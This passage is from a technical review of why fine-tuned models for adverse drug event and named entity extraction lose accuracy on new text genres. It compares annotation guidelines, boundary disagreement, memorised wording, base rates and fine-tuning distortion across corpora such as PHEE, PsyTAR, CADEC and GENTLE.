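Dai and colleagues found these problems by reading the errors of models trained on PHEE and on PsyTAR. Models trained on either corpus made the same errors on severity words and benefits. Many of the errors made only by models trained on the other corpus involved lists, but there is no count, so the effect of different rules has to be estimated another way. The three corpora of posts allow a rough estimate. CADEC and CADECv2 follow largely the same guideline, and the target drops between them are −1.7 and 3.1.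 PsyTAR comes from the same website, but a different team labelled it under a different guideline. The four target drops between PsyTAR and the two CADEC corpora range from 8.7 to 14.3 and average about 12. So a change of guideline within one genre adds something like 11 points to the drop, and probably less, because the drugs under review change as well.

The benchmark by Calderon and colleagues gives a similar hint. They tried to avoid changes in annotation guidelines, and in five of the seven tasks all the domains come from a single dataset. For the two sentiment tasks, they combined datasets from separate sources, and these tasks have the largest average drops. With only two such tasks, this could easily be a coincidence, and nobody has tested whether it is.

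### Boundaries and the supposed ceiling

Even annotators who share a guideline often disagree about where a mention begins and ends. Dai and colleagues measured agreement on CADECv2 by scoring one annotator's labels against another's with F1 and averaging over pairs of annotators. Strict agreement, which requires the same boundaries, was 67.4, compared with 46.6 on CADEC's diclofenac posts. Relaxed agreement on those CADEC posts, which requires only overlap, was 68.7, so when two annotators marked overlapping text, they chose different boundaries about a third of the time.

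A model can score higher than these figures, even though they measure how often people agree with one another. The CADECv2 model scores 72.0 on its own corpus, compared with the agreement figure of 67.4. To see how this can happen, suppose annotators include a type of modifier 70% of the time, more or less at random. Two of them will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, but a model that always includes the modifier will agree with any one annotator in 70% of cases. Training on the target corpus teaches a model the most common choice, which is a better guess at what an annotator will do than another annotator's choice.

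A model trained on another genre has not learned the target corpus's annotation habits. It is like a new annotator who has never seen the guideline, so agreement between human annotators is a fairer guide to the score it could reach. If such a model understood every diclofenac post perfectly but disagreed with the reference boundaries as much as CADEC's annotators disagreed with each other, it would score about 47. A CADEC-trained model scores 67.7 on the whole corpus, so a drop of around 20 points would be compatible with perfect understanding. The estimate of 47 is pessimistic in practice, since a model trained on PsyTAR, whose guideline differs from CADEC's, still scores 59.0 on CADEC.

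No such allowance comes close to explaining the PHEE model's strict score of 6.5 on PsyTAR. For boundaries to be the main reason, the model would have to find most of the side effects and get their boundaries wrong nearly every time. If its relaxed score were 60, for example, about nine in ten of its matches would need the wrong boundary. The boundary errors that Dai and colleagues quote are mostly small, such as a missing "an" before "increase in risk of bleeding". But they published only strict scores. Relaxed scores for the same models would settle the matter and would take little work to compute.

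### Biomedical tools on unfamiliar corpora

*HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition and normalization tools* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly a boundary rule can distort a score. The team surveyed 28 tools that find things like genes and diseases in scientific text and picked five that anyone can install or use online. They ran these on three corpora that, according to the documentation, none of the tools had trained on: MedMentions (4,392 abstracts with chemicals and diseases), tmVar (500 abstracts with genes) and BioID (figure captions with species). One of the corpora behind their own tool, HunFlair2, shared 2,172 sentences with tmVar, so they removed the overlap from HunFlair2's training data.

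The main test required each tool to find a mention and link it to the right database entry, such as the number for a particular human gene. The table gives average F1 for that task and for finding the mention alone. The strict score here allows a boundary to be off by one character. The lenient score counts an output as correct if it contains the true mention or lies inside it.

| Tool | Finding and linking | Finding, strict | Finding, lenient |
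|---|---|---|---|
| HunFlair2 | 58.8 | 66.7 | 72.4 |
| PubTator | 54.3 | 58.6 | 63.7 |
| SciSpacy | 37.6 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| BERN2 | 36.9 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| bent | 24.4 | 65.3 | 71.1 |

These are poor results for mature tools. PubTator's developers reported 80.7 for diseases on one corpus, but it scored 41 here. BERN2's developers reported 93.9 for diseases, but it scored 47 here. The comparison is loose, as Sänger and colleagues point out. The published figures come from other corpora and cover only the linking step, and BERN2's are accuracies, not F1 scores. The study also has no models trained on the three test corpora, so it has no TT and we can't compute a target drop.

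PubTator scored higher for genes on tmVar (86) than in its own published test (72.7) because tmVar was an easier target. About 96% of the genes in tmVar are human, compared with 48% in the earlier corpus, and it is much easier to link a gene name when the species is nearly always the same.

The clearest boundary effect is in BERN2's score for finding genes, which rises from 48.1 under strict matching to 88.8 under lenient matching. BERN2 often returns "AKT-1 gene" where the annotators marked only "AKT-1", so the 40-point gap comes largely from including the word "gene". Linking errors can be just as systematic. The tool bent scores 82 F1 for finding genes but 0.5 when the database entry must also match, because it repeatedly linked human genes to those of other species. For example, it linked every mention of BRCA1, the breast cancer gene, to the capuchin monkey version. BERN2 and bent also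 lost most of their score on species by linking "mouse" to a slightly different entry from the one the annotators used.

A score near zero can come from the same error repeated thousands of times, which may matter when interpreting the scores for ADEs. Lenient scoring helped the four tools other than BERN2 less, adding between 5 and 7 points to their averages, and the best lenient average is still only 72.4. Corpora disagree even about "breast and ovarian cancer", which can be annotated as one mention, as "breast" and "ovarian cancer", or as "breast ... cancer" and "ovarian cancer". Sänger and colleagues did not analyse the annotation guidelines before the test because they feared that doing so would make any comparison impossible.

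### One guideline, nine news topics

Measuring the drop that remains when the labelling rules stay the same requires different kinds of text labelled under a single guideline. Agarwal and Nenkova (2023), in *Named Entity Recognition in a Very Homogeneous Domain*, built such a corpus from *New York Times* sentences published between 1987 and 2007. They sorted the sentences by newsroom desk into nine topics, including foreign news, business, sports and classifieds (with obituaries). Freelance annotators who had passed two rounds of practice marked people, places and organisations, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the results.

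BERT-large was fine-tuned on each topic in turn and tested on all nine, with three runs each. The models averaged 94.9 F1 on their own topic and 86.4 on other topics, an average target drop of 8.5 points with the newspaper, language and annotation guideline held constant. Differences in difficulty between target topics explain little of this drop, since every in-topic score lies between 92.0 and 96.9.

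Two topics raise the average drop. Models trained on other topics averaged 17 points below the local model on classifieds and 14 points below on sports. On the remaining topics the gap was between 5 and 9 points, and much of that came from the model trained on classifieds, which scored only 64.2 on foreign news, where the local model scored 96.9. Measured by the median instead of the mean, the drop is below 5 points for seven of the nine topics.

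Agarwal and Nenkova attribute the two hard cases, death notices and sports sentences, to the text itself, and an annotation rule cannot have caused either. Death notices open in a form that other news never uses, such as "WEISER–Joel, passed away on March 31st, 2007." Sports sentences often leave out what a reader of the page would already know. "Pollin clashed with Jordan", for example, doesn't show whether Pollin and Jordan are people, places or teams.

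Much of the loss can also be recovered with little new data. Adding ten sentences from each of the other eight topics to the classifieds training set raised the model's average score over all nine topics from 76.6 to 84.4, and its score on foreign news from 64.2 to 82.6. So few examples would be unlikely to help this much if the model had not already learned to recognize people and places.

They also trained a model on 3,000 sentences from CoNLL 2003, a standard news corpus whose guideline they had copied. The model averaged 86.3 on the nine topics, almost exactly the same as a model trained on another desk of the *New York Times*. It did well on topics that CoNLL covers, such as foreign news and sports, but scored only 64.8 on classifieds. When the guideline is the same, the kind of sentence seems to matter more than who published it.

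### One guideline, twenty genres

*GENTLE* (2023) tests a harsher change than a shift in news topic. It is a small English corpus of eight deliberately unusual genres, including legal documents, medical notes, poetry, mathematical proofs and threat letters. It extends GUM, a corpus with 12 more ordinary genres such as news, fiction, interviews and Reddit posts, and its annotators followed GUM's scheme. They marked ordinary noun phrases as well as names, allowed mentions to contain other mentions, and used ten categories, such as person, event, substance and abstract thing.

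A neural model trained on GUM's 12 genres scored 76.9 F1 on GUM's own test set and 72.7 on GENTLE, an average drop of about 4 points. The largest drop was 13 points, on legal documents.

GENTLE has only about 2,000 words per genre, too few to train on, so there is no TT here either. As a substitute, we can use agreement between annotators, who labelled about a tenth of the corpus a second time. The agreement between the two sets of labels gives an idea of how hard each genre is for people.

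| GENTLE genre | Agreement between annotators (F1) | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 96.7 | 82.7 |
| Dictionary entries | 84.3 | 65.9 |
| Legal documents | 83.6 | 63.9 |
| Poetry | 78.9 | 71.3 |
| Threat letters | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Course syllabuses | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Medical notes | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Esports commentary | 70.2 | 67.5 |

On mathematical proofs, the model scores 14 points below human agreement, which is almost perfect because most of the mentions are variables. Source drop doesn't show this gap, since the model scores higher on proofs than on its own test set. This looks like the unobserved scenario, in which an easy target hides a real loss. On medical notes the source drop is 4 points, but the model matches the reference labels as well as a second human does, so the drop may not reflect a failure to transfer. The model clearly fails to transfer to legal documents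 and dictionary entries, where it scores almost 20 points below the second annotator.

The model also scores only 68.6 on the news in GUM's test set, even though news was one of its training genres. It scores higher on five of the eight genres it had never seen. Measuring drops from the source average of 76.9 would not show this.

These figures are rough because the second annotation covers only 200 to 250 words per genre and did not go through the checks that the reference labels had passed. The table uses the model's full-text scores because the published scores for the short excerpts are identical to them in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Most of the model's errors on GENTLE involved boundaries, especially around coordination, appositions and prepositional phrases. A shared guideline does not prevent all of these errors, because long, nested phrases are hard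 to delimit in an unfamiliar genre even when everyone agrees on the right answer.

### How much remains for ADEs

With the annotation guideline fixed, the average loss is about 4 points in one study and 8.5 in the other, and the worst single case is 33 points, all far below the 53-point average for ADEs between genres. But the difference can't all be attributed to annotation rules. GUM's model learned from 12 genres, while MultiADE's models each learned from one. The models in the news study extracted names of people, places and organisations, which are much more like drug names than like side effects. MultiADE's drug models lose an average of 14 points between genres, which is not so far from 8.5, even though their guidelines vary as well.

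No one has tested transfer between notes, articles and posts labelled for ADEs under one guideline, which would settle the question. The best available estimate comes from transfers within a genre. A change of guideline between two corpora of posts lowers the score by around 11 points at most. Between the two corpora of clinical notes, where the hospital and patients also change, the average target drop is 16 points. PHEE's guideline differs more from the others than they do from each other, because of how it handles lists and beneficial effects. Even if that doubled the drop caused by a mismatch, to between 22 and 32 points, a loss of 20 to 30 points would remain. The true remainder for any one pair of corpora could lie outside that range. For transfers that score below 10, such as PHEE to PsyTAR, it is likely to be larger, around 30 to 40 points.

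## Why do fine-tuned models miss or invent mentions in a new genre?

Experiments on news and biomedical text show directly that fine-tuned models fail in a new genre partly because they have memorised the wording of their training mentions. For adverse drug events (ADEs), there are three other likely causes: the new genre lacks some context cues, its rate of mentions is very different, and the training data contains few symptoms that are not side effects. MultiADE does not separate these causes, but calculations from its corpus counts narrow the possibilities. Fine-tuning may also damage the encoder itself. There is good evidence for this in image recognition, but very little so far in information extraction.

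### Memorised wording

A model trained on hundreds of examples of "nausea" as a side effect can label it as one again without using the rest of the sentence. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) measured how much three pre-BERT systems relied on this kind of recall. They trained the systems to find people, places and organisations in news, blogs, phone calls, tweets and other text, and scored names that appear in the training data separately from names that don't. When training and test text came from the same corpus, F1 averaged 76.7 on seen names and 53.8 on unseen ones. When the systems were trained on one large news corpus and tested on the others, the averages were 56.1 and 47.7.

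The familiar names lost 21 points and the new ones only 6, so unfamiliar names can't account for the whole loss. A change in capitalization alone can be enough to make a model fail. F1 fell to 0 on one corpus of broadcast news, where names are all in lower case, because the names in the training corpus began with capitals. Still, a plain look-up list of the training names predicted fairly well which corpora the real systems would do poorly on.

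Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, ran a finer test on modern encoders, including BioBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on biomedical articles. They sorted the disease mentions in the test set of BC5CDR, a corpus of biomedical literature, into three groups: mentions that also occur in the training set, new names for diseases that appear there under other names, and diseases that don't appear there at all.

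| Model | Recall, seen mentions | Recall, new names | Recall, new diseases | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 79.9 |
| Look-up list | 96.7 | 0 | 0 | 67.8 |

The look-up list gets an F1 of 67.8 because 62% of the test mentions also occur in the training set. If none of them did, recall would be about 74 instead of 86 for BioBERT, and about 64 instead of 81 for BERT. RoBERTa, the encoder behind the ADE models in MultiADE, is a general-purpose model like BERT, so BERT's loss of around 18 points is a better guide to how those models would do than BioBERT's. That loss is large, but much smaller than the 62 points of F1 that the PHEE model loses on PsyTAR.

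A weakness of this comparison is that the names of new diseases in journal articles still tend to look like disease names. When a mention has an unfamiliar form, recall can fall much further, even within one genre. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" from abstracts. BioBERT found 45.7% of the occurrences after training on the NCBI-disease corpus and 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. When Kim and Kang changed every "COVID-19" to "COVID" and left the rest of the text alone, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%, respectively.

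The hyphen and number in "COVID-19" caused much of the model's failure to recognize it. In BC5CDR, names with that form are chemicals, such as "FLA-63". NCBI-disease contains a disease called "EA-2", and when Kim and Kang shortened that name to "EA" in the training data, recall on "COVID-19" dropped from 45.7% to 11.2%. This is probably the best evidence that surface form alone can push a score close to zero. The model missed COVID-19 even though many of the sentences made it obvious that it was a disease, for instance by mentioning its treatment or death toll.

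Fine-tuned models also learn which label a word usually had in training and tend to repeat it in new text. Kim and Kang read 100 of BioBERT's errors on new mentions and attributed 36 to this bias. In one sentence, BioBERT found "anterior infarction" but missed the abbreviation "ANT-MI" right after it, apparently because "MI" had appeared only at the start of mentions in the training data. Kim and Kang then reduced the weight of words with very one-sided labels during training. Recall rose by only 2.2 points on new names and 1.0 on new diseases, while overall F1 fell by 1.0.

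Newer models still have this problem. In *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for finding names in classical Sanskrit, fine-tuned models had some of the largest gaps between seen and unseen names, while Google's Gemini still found 56% to 67% of the unseen ones. The benchmark also contains 1,227 mentions whose correct label is not the usual one for that expression. The fine-tuned models mislabeled 27% to 33% of these, at least as many as they labeled correctly. Medical text has similar ambiguities. For example, "nausea" can be a side effect or a symptom of the illness, depending on the sentence.

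Dai and colleagues did not split their ADE scores into seen and unseen mentions, but they point out that CADECv2 and PsyTAR share few ADE mentions. A model trained on CADECv2 still scores 57.8 on PsyTAR. It can't have reached that score by recalling whole mentions.

### Wording against context

A model that does not recognise a mention has to rely on the words around it. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much information BERT gets from a word itself and from its context. They fine-tuned it on news to find names, then tested it on news and on Wikipedia. In one test, they hid the word the model had to label. They also trained a version on single words without context.

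| Input to BERT | F1 on news | F1 on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 92.5 | 75.2 |
| Word alone | 80.3 | 58.0 |
| Sentence with the word hidden | 51.6 | 52.2 |

The word-only version lost 22 points on Wikipedia, while the context-only version lost nothing. About 65% of the name words in the news test set occur in the training data, compared with 42% of those in the Wikipedia set, so unfamiliar names seem to be the main cause of this loss.

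Context does not always transfer this well. An older recurrent network that used only context fell from 59.8 on news to 30.2 on Wikipedia, probably because it had learned patterns peculiar to the news corpus. Almost a third of the organisations in the news test set are teams in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and the Wikipedia set has no such results. MUC-6, another news corpus, has a different pattern, in which about 35% of the people in the test set have a title like "Mr." before their name.

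BERT also made poor use of the information it had. If the better answer for each word could be picked from the word-only and context-only versions, the score on Wikipedia would be 86.8, nearly 12 points above BERT with the whole sentence. On news, picking this way gains nothing. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the right answer already, but the gain on Wikipedia means that one of the two simpler versions got some of the mentions right that BERT got wrong.

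### Context cues that posts lack

Context should matter more for recognizing side effects than for recognizing names of people, because a symptom is an adverse drug event (ADE) only if a drug caused it. Dai and colleagues examined the errors that six models made on PHEE and PsyTAR, the pair of corpora with the least vocabulary in common. Three of the models were trained on PHEE and three on PsyTAR.

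The errors that all six models made were mostly misses, with few false positives. On PsyTAR, most of the difficulty came from slang and everyday language, such as "alter your thinking". One patient on the antidepressant Cymbalta felt "nervous and speeding", and only the rest of the post shows that "speeding" is a side effect and not a traffic offence.

These findings explain less about transfer than they seem to. Models trained on PsyTAR missed the same slang, so slang is hard even for a model that has trained on it. The low number of false positives is also weak evidence, because an error was counted only if all six models made it. Models trained on such different corpora are unlikely to invent exactly the same wrong span, so this count leaves out most inventions. The PHEE models could still return many false side effects of their own.

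Dai and colleagues then examined the errors on PsyTAR that only the PHEE models made. They conjecture that a model trained on journal articles could come to depend on phrases like "associated with" or "developed", which journal authors usually use to link a drug to a reaction. Many PsyTAR examples are bare lists of side effects without such phrases. Conversely, a model trained on posts may never learn to use these phrases, and so may miss a reaction whose formal medical name is new to it.

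PHEE's labels make the first half of this explanation plausible. Its annotators marked 4,465 words that signal an adverse event, such as "developed", nearly one for each of the 4,630 effects, so models almost always have a cue to learn from. That doesn't prove they use it, and Dai and colleagues report no experiment that would. One could test this by deleting the cue words from PHEE's test sentences, or putting "I developed" in front of PsyTAR's lists, and seeing whether recall changes. Until someone does, the best support comes from other tasks, like the sports results above.

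### How often side effects occur

The rate of ADEs is easy to measure, unlike the use of context cues. The rates below are the number of ADE mentions in each corpus divided by the number of sentences.

| Corpus | Genre | ADEs per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | Clinical notes | 0.02 |
| MADE | Clinical notes | 0.03 |
| PHEE | Articles | 0.96 |
| PsyTAR | Online posts | 1.33 |
| CADEC | Online posts | 0.83 |
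| CADECv2 | Online posts | 1.05 |

At least 97% of the sentences in n2c2 contain no ADE, so a model should extract nothing from nearly all of them. The imbalance is more extreme for a span-based model, which classifies every candidate span. A sentence of 24 words, about the average in n2c2, has 164 spans of up to eight words. Across the whole corpus, roughly one span in 6,800 is an ADE, compared with one in 108 in CADECv2. A classifier that rejected every span in n2c2 would be right 99.985% of the time.

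Training on n2c2 does push the model beyond that, since each missed ADE adds to the loss. But it also trains the model to label a span as an ADE only when the evidence is strong because, by Bayes' rule, a span with the same wording is less likely to be an ADE where ADEs are rarer. ADEs are about 64 times as common per span in CADECv2 as in n2c2. If a span's wording gives it a 90% chance of being an ADE at CADECv2's rate, the same wording gives it only about a 12% chance at n2c2's rate, and the model rejects it. On a forum, where the wording is unfamiliar and the evidence already weak, the model could easily reject nearly every span.

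Differences in density don't fully explain the loss of accuracy. PHEE has 40 times as many ADEs per sentence as n2c2, yet the n2c2 model scores 34.5 on PHEE and only 0.2 on PsyTAR. The PHEE model, trained on a corpus about as dense as the forum posts, scores only 6.5 on PsyTAR. The low base rate probably lowers scores when unfamiliar wording gives the model too little evidence to overcome it.

Augenstein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the share of words inside names and the F1 of one of their systems. However, that system was trained and tested on the same corpora, so the result doesn't show what happens when that share changes between training and testing. To test this with the ADE models, someone could multiply the n2c2 model's odds of "ADE" by 64 on every span, without retraining, and count how many side effects it then finds in CADECv2.

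### Symptoms that are not side effects

A model trained on posts could make the opposite error on clinical notes and return too many mentions, because most complaints in drug reviews are side effects (ADEs). ADEs make up 86% of the labelled health complaints in CADEC and 85% in CADECv2. The rest are diseases, symptoms of those diseases and unclear findings. The share is lower in PsyTAR, at 63%, because its annotators also marked many drug indications, withdrawal symptoms and signs of illness.

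In MADE, the annotators labelled 1,940 ADEs and 39,383 other signs, symptoms and diseases. A model that has learned to tag any complaint would do well on CADEC and terribly here. If it found all 41,323 with perfect boundaries, then

precision = 1,940 / 41,323 = 4.7%

recall = 100%

F1 = 2 × 0.047 × 1 / (0.047 + 1) = 0.09, or 9 out of 100

The models trained on posts score 5.5, 11.7 and 13.6 on MADE, close to the illustration's F1 of around 9. The illustration shows how such scores could arise but doesn't establish the cause, because many different failures would produce a similar F1. When precision is this low, F1 hardly depends on recall, so a model that tagged a random 60% of the complaints would still score 8.7. The CADECv2 model's F1 of 13.6 also requires a precision of at least 7.3%, so that model must be doing better than indiscriminate tagging.

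The model trained on PsyTAR does worst on MADE, with an F1 of 5.5. This explanation implies that it should do best, because PsyTAR gives a model the most practice in telling side effects from other complaints. But PsyTAR is the smallest of the three corpora and covers four antidepressants, whereas MADE's patients have cancer, so size and subject matter could also have affected the score. Separate precision and recall figures would show whether these models mainly invent mentions or mainly miss them, but Dai and colleagues report only F1.

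Direct experimental evidence on missing negatives comes from a single genre, tweets. In *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media*, Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2022) noticed that datasets of adverse drug events (ADEs) contain few denials of a side effect, such as "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia". They trained four BERT-type models on 846 tweets with ADEs and 778 without. The test set had 540 real tweets, including 73 denials. On the denials, BERT returned an average of 74 false ADEs, about one per tweet.

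The team then rewrote training tweets as denials, mostly with small edits. For example, a complaint about restless legs on the drug quetiapine became "no #restlesslegs for me". Adding 251 of these denials to the training set cut BERT's false ADEs on the real denials from 74.0 to 29.6, and those of EnDR-BERT, the best of the four models, from 60.6 to 15.2.

Part of this drop occurred because BERT labeled ADEs less readily overall. Its false ADEs also fell by 13% to 30% on the other kinds of tweet, and its recall dropped from 65.7 to 60.2. But the 60% fall on denials is too large for this to be the main reason. The models had evidently not learned to leave out denied side effects because their training data contained hardly any denials, and a few hundred examples improved this considerably.

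How far this carries over to MADE is uncertain, because its other complaints include symptoms that the patient really has, from the cancer or something else, and recognising those requires more than detecting the word "not". But clinical notes also contain many denials ("denies nausea"), and a model trained on posts might make the same errors on those as BERT did on tweets.

### Does fine-tuning damage the encoder?

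Fine-tuning itself may reduce accuracy on a new genre, whatever the training data contain. It trains a new classifier, which starts with random weights, together with an encoder whose vectors, or features, are already useful. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this changes the features more for inputs like the training examples than for other inputs. The classifier adapts to the changed features and then does badly on inputs whose features changed less. The paper compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the classifier.

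For example, suppose the right answer is always y = x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder already computes that sum. The model's prediction is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the classifier's weight and b₁ and b₂ are the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning starts with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and v = 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 1, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning also changes b₁, but b₂ stays the same because x₂ = 0 in the training data, so its gradient is zero. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops once vb₁ = 1. Solving these two equations gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The fine-tuned model therefore predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data exactly but is 21% too low when only x₂ is nonzero.

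Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a two-layer linear network from a randomly initialized classifier leaves some error outside the range of the training data, even when the pretrained features are perfect, whereas linear probing leaves none. The error is present throughout training, so stopping early does not eliminate it. The proof assumes some mild conditions on how the features and training data line up.

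They then tested the idea with deep networks across ten changes of image distribution, such as from sketches to photographs. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Same distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The combined method does best because the classifier is already good when fine-tuning begins, so the encoder changes little. Measurements on one set of animal pictures agree with this. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for other images, a small difference in the predicted direction. With linear probing first, both distances were about one-twentieth as large.

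The effect depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker encoder, fine-tuning beat linear probing on new animal pictures by 71% to 66%. It also scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set built to closely resemble the training data. Moving from journal articles to forum posts is surely a large shift, but it is unclear whether RoBERTa's features for side effects are good enough to be worth preserving.

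None of these experiments used text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends them to language models, which were trained to classify sentiment in Amazon reviews and tested on three other datasets as new distributions. Probing before fine-tuning again changed the features less and made the models more robust. The evidence for extraction is only indirect. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), light fine-tuning of large language models on entity recognition changed their scores on most general tests by −4.3% to +3.0%. That is little damage, but those models are far larger than RoBERTa, and the tests did not involve extraction from a new genre.

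The drug-name results in MultiADE are a reason to doubt that distortion is the main cause of the ADE losses. The drug models go through the same kind of fine-tuning and keep most of their accuracy in a new genre, so distortion would have to harm the extraction of side effects far more than that of drug names. This is possible, because drug names look alike in both genres, while patients' descriptions of side effects are much further from the training examples, where the theory predicts errors. A simple check would be to train the ADE classifier on a frozen RoBERTa. If that model scored no higher than 6.5 on PsyTAR, distortion could hardly explain the fine-tuned model's low score.

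## Why do some transfers hold up better than others?

A model keeps most of its accuracy in a new genre if the things it extracts have the same names there, as drugs do. Descriptions of side effects change with the genre, so models for adverse drug events (ADEs) transfer well only between corpora of the same genre. Journal sentences are a partial exception, because models trained on other genres do better on them than the journal-trained model does on those genres. Measures of the distance between two corpora predict little about how well a model will transfer, mainly because they ignore the labels.

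### Drug names and descriptions of side effects

Drug names can be listed almost completely. Wegner and colleagues compiled a list from sources such as the DrugBank database and a website of brand names, and a rule-based program used it to find drugs in text. By contrast, nobody could list every way a patient might describe nausea. This difference shows in how often each distinct wording recurs in the MultiADE corpora.

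| Corpus | Drug mentions per distinct wording | ADE mentions per distinct wording |
|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| MADE | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| PHEE | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| PsyTAR | Not labelled | 1.6 |
| CADEC | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| CADECv2 | 8.0 | 2.6 |

These ratios rise with the number of mentions because common wordings recur, so n2c2's 26,800 drug mentions inflate its ratio for drugs. PHEE is a fairer comparison because it has similar numbers of drug and ADE mentions, and there a drug wording still recurs almost three times as often as an ADE wording. PHEE's effects are also long, averaging 3.67 tokens according to *PHEE*, which leaves more room for variation and boundary errors.

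Memorising the list can't be the whole explanation, though. The CADEC model scores 71.9 on n2c2, which has nine times as many distinct drug wordings as CADEC, so it almost certainly recognises many drugs that weren't in its fine-tuning data. Their names may have appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data, and many drug names also look alike (atorvastatin, simvastatin).

German data also suggest this. In *NER-D*, Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 entity datasets and concluded that scores depend more on a dataset's label set and annotation procedure than on its domain. Of the two medical datasets, GERNERMED labels drugs and details such as strength and dosage, while HUMADEX labels problems, treatments and tests. The models scored between 80 and 96 on GERNERMED and between 64 and 68 on HUMADEX, although HUMADEX has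 15 times as many training sentences.

They always trained and tested on the same dataset, so their result measures how hard a category is to learn, not how well it transfers. In MultiADE, ADEs are harder to learn than drug names and also transfer worse.

### Corpora of the same genre

The ADE model trained on CADECv2 scores 57.8 on PsyTAR, 84% of the score of a model trained on PsyTAR. Dai and colleagues find this encouraging because the corpora share few ADE mentions and, they write, focus on different medications. They infer that the model recognises new side effects from the context.

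The medications partly overlap. CADECv2 includes posts about duloxetine, the generic name of Cymbalta, which is one of PsyTAR's four antidepressants. Both corpora come from AskaPatient, so they could also share some reviews. But this overlap probably isn't the main reason for the good score, since the model trained on CADEC, which covers no antidepressants and has far fewer ADEs, still scores 54.2 on PsyTAR.

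The low overlap in ADE mentions can also understate how similar the mentions are, because the measure compares whole mentions and includes only those that occur more than once in a corpus. It counts "severe nausea" and "nausea" as different, although a model that has learned one will have little trouble with the other. The score could therefore come from shared words inside the mentions as well as from context. Posts on AskaPatient also share a form, with short first-person sentences and lists of complaints. MultiADE can't separate the effect of this form from that of the website, since all its posts come from AskaPatient.

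Training on a more varied vocabulary doesn't seem to help a model with a new genre. Dai and colleagues found that ADE mentions vary most in PHEE and much less in clinical notes. But on the three corpora of posts, the model trained on PHEE averages only 10, hardly more than the 8 averaged by the model trained on MADE, a corpus of clinical notes.

Testing the effect of genre closeness without changing the annotation guideline requires data on names. *YoNER* (Falola, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) labels people, places and organisations in five genres of text in Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. Its annotators followed the guideline of MasakhaNER, an existing news corpus. The table compares an encoder trained on 6,877 news sentences with the same encoder trained on a mixture that included 200 sentences from each of the five genres.

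| Test genre | Trained on news | Trained on all five genres |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77.9 | 79.6 |
| Bible | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| Radio | 70.5 | 90.8 |
| Blogs | 59.1 | 76.1 |
| Films | 50.7 | 53.7 |

The largest failure to transfer is on radio, where the news model scores 20 points below the mixed model. The news model's score falls furthest on film dialogue, 37 points below its 88.0 on news, but the mixed model does hardly better there, so most of that loss is due to the difficulty of film dialogue itself. Falola and colleagues single out films and blogs as the hard cases. Annotators also agreed least on films, with a kappa of 0.30 for whole mentions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

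Wikipedia, another formal written genre, is the closest to news by either measure. This supports Falola and colleagues' view that formal genres transfer well to each other. Radio fits that view less well because it includes news programmes, but it also includes talk shows and colloquial speech.

### Why journal sentences are an easier target than source

Transfers between PHEE and the other corpora are lopsided, always in the same direction.

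| Other corpus | Trained on it, tested on PHEE | Trained on PHEE, tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| n2c2 | 34.5 | 7.7 |
| MADE | 23.9 | 10.5 |
| PsyTAR | 27.6 | 6.5 |
| CADEC | 22.5 | 13.1 |
| CADECv2 | 38.7 | 10.3 |

BART shows the same pattern between posts and PHEE. Differences in the amount of training data can produce this kind of asymmetry. In the Yorùbá experiments, models trained on one of the other genres did badly on news, which Falola and colleagues attribute to the news corpus being much larger. Data size can't explain the asymmetry between PHEE and PsyTAR, which have similar numbers of ADEs.

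A more promising explanation is how PHEE's sentences were chosen. They come from abstracts in two older corpora, and only sentences that report at least one harmful or beneficial drug effect were kept. The resulting 4,827 sentences contain 5,019 such events, of which 534 are beneficial. Testing on PHEE therefore doesn't measure how often a model extracts events from sentences that contain none, and training on it gives a model almost no examples where the correct output is empty.

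A calculation shows how much the choice of sentences could matter for the test scores. Suppose a model finds 30% of the ADEs in any corpus and makes one false extraction in every ten sentences. Per 1,000 sentences of PHEE, with 956 ADEs, it makes 287 correct extractions, 100 false ones and 669 misses:

F1 = 2 × 287 / (2 × 287 + 100 + 669) = 0.43

On n2c2, which has only 24 ADEs per 1,000 sentences, the same behaviour gives an F1 of 0.11, so the selection of sentences could explain much of the asymmetry between articles and clinical notes. But the model would score 0.44 on PsyTAR and 0.42 on CADEC. False alarms lower F1 no more on these posts about side effects than on PHEE, so the selection doesn't explain why the posts are a harder target.

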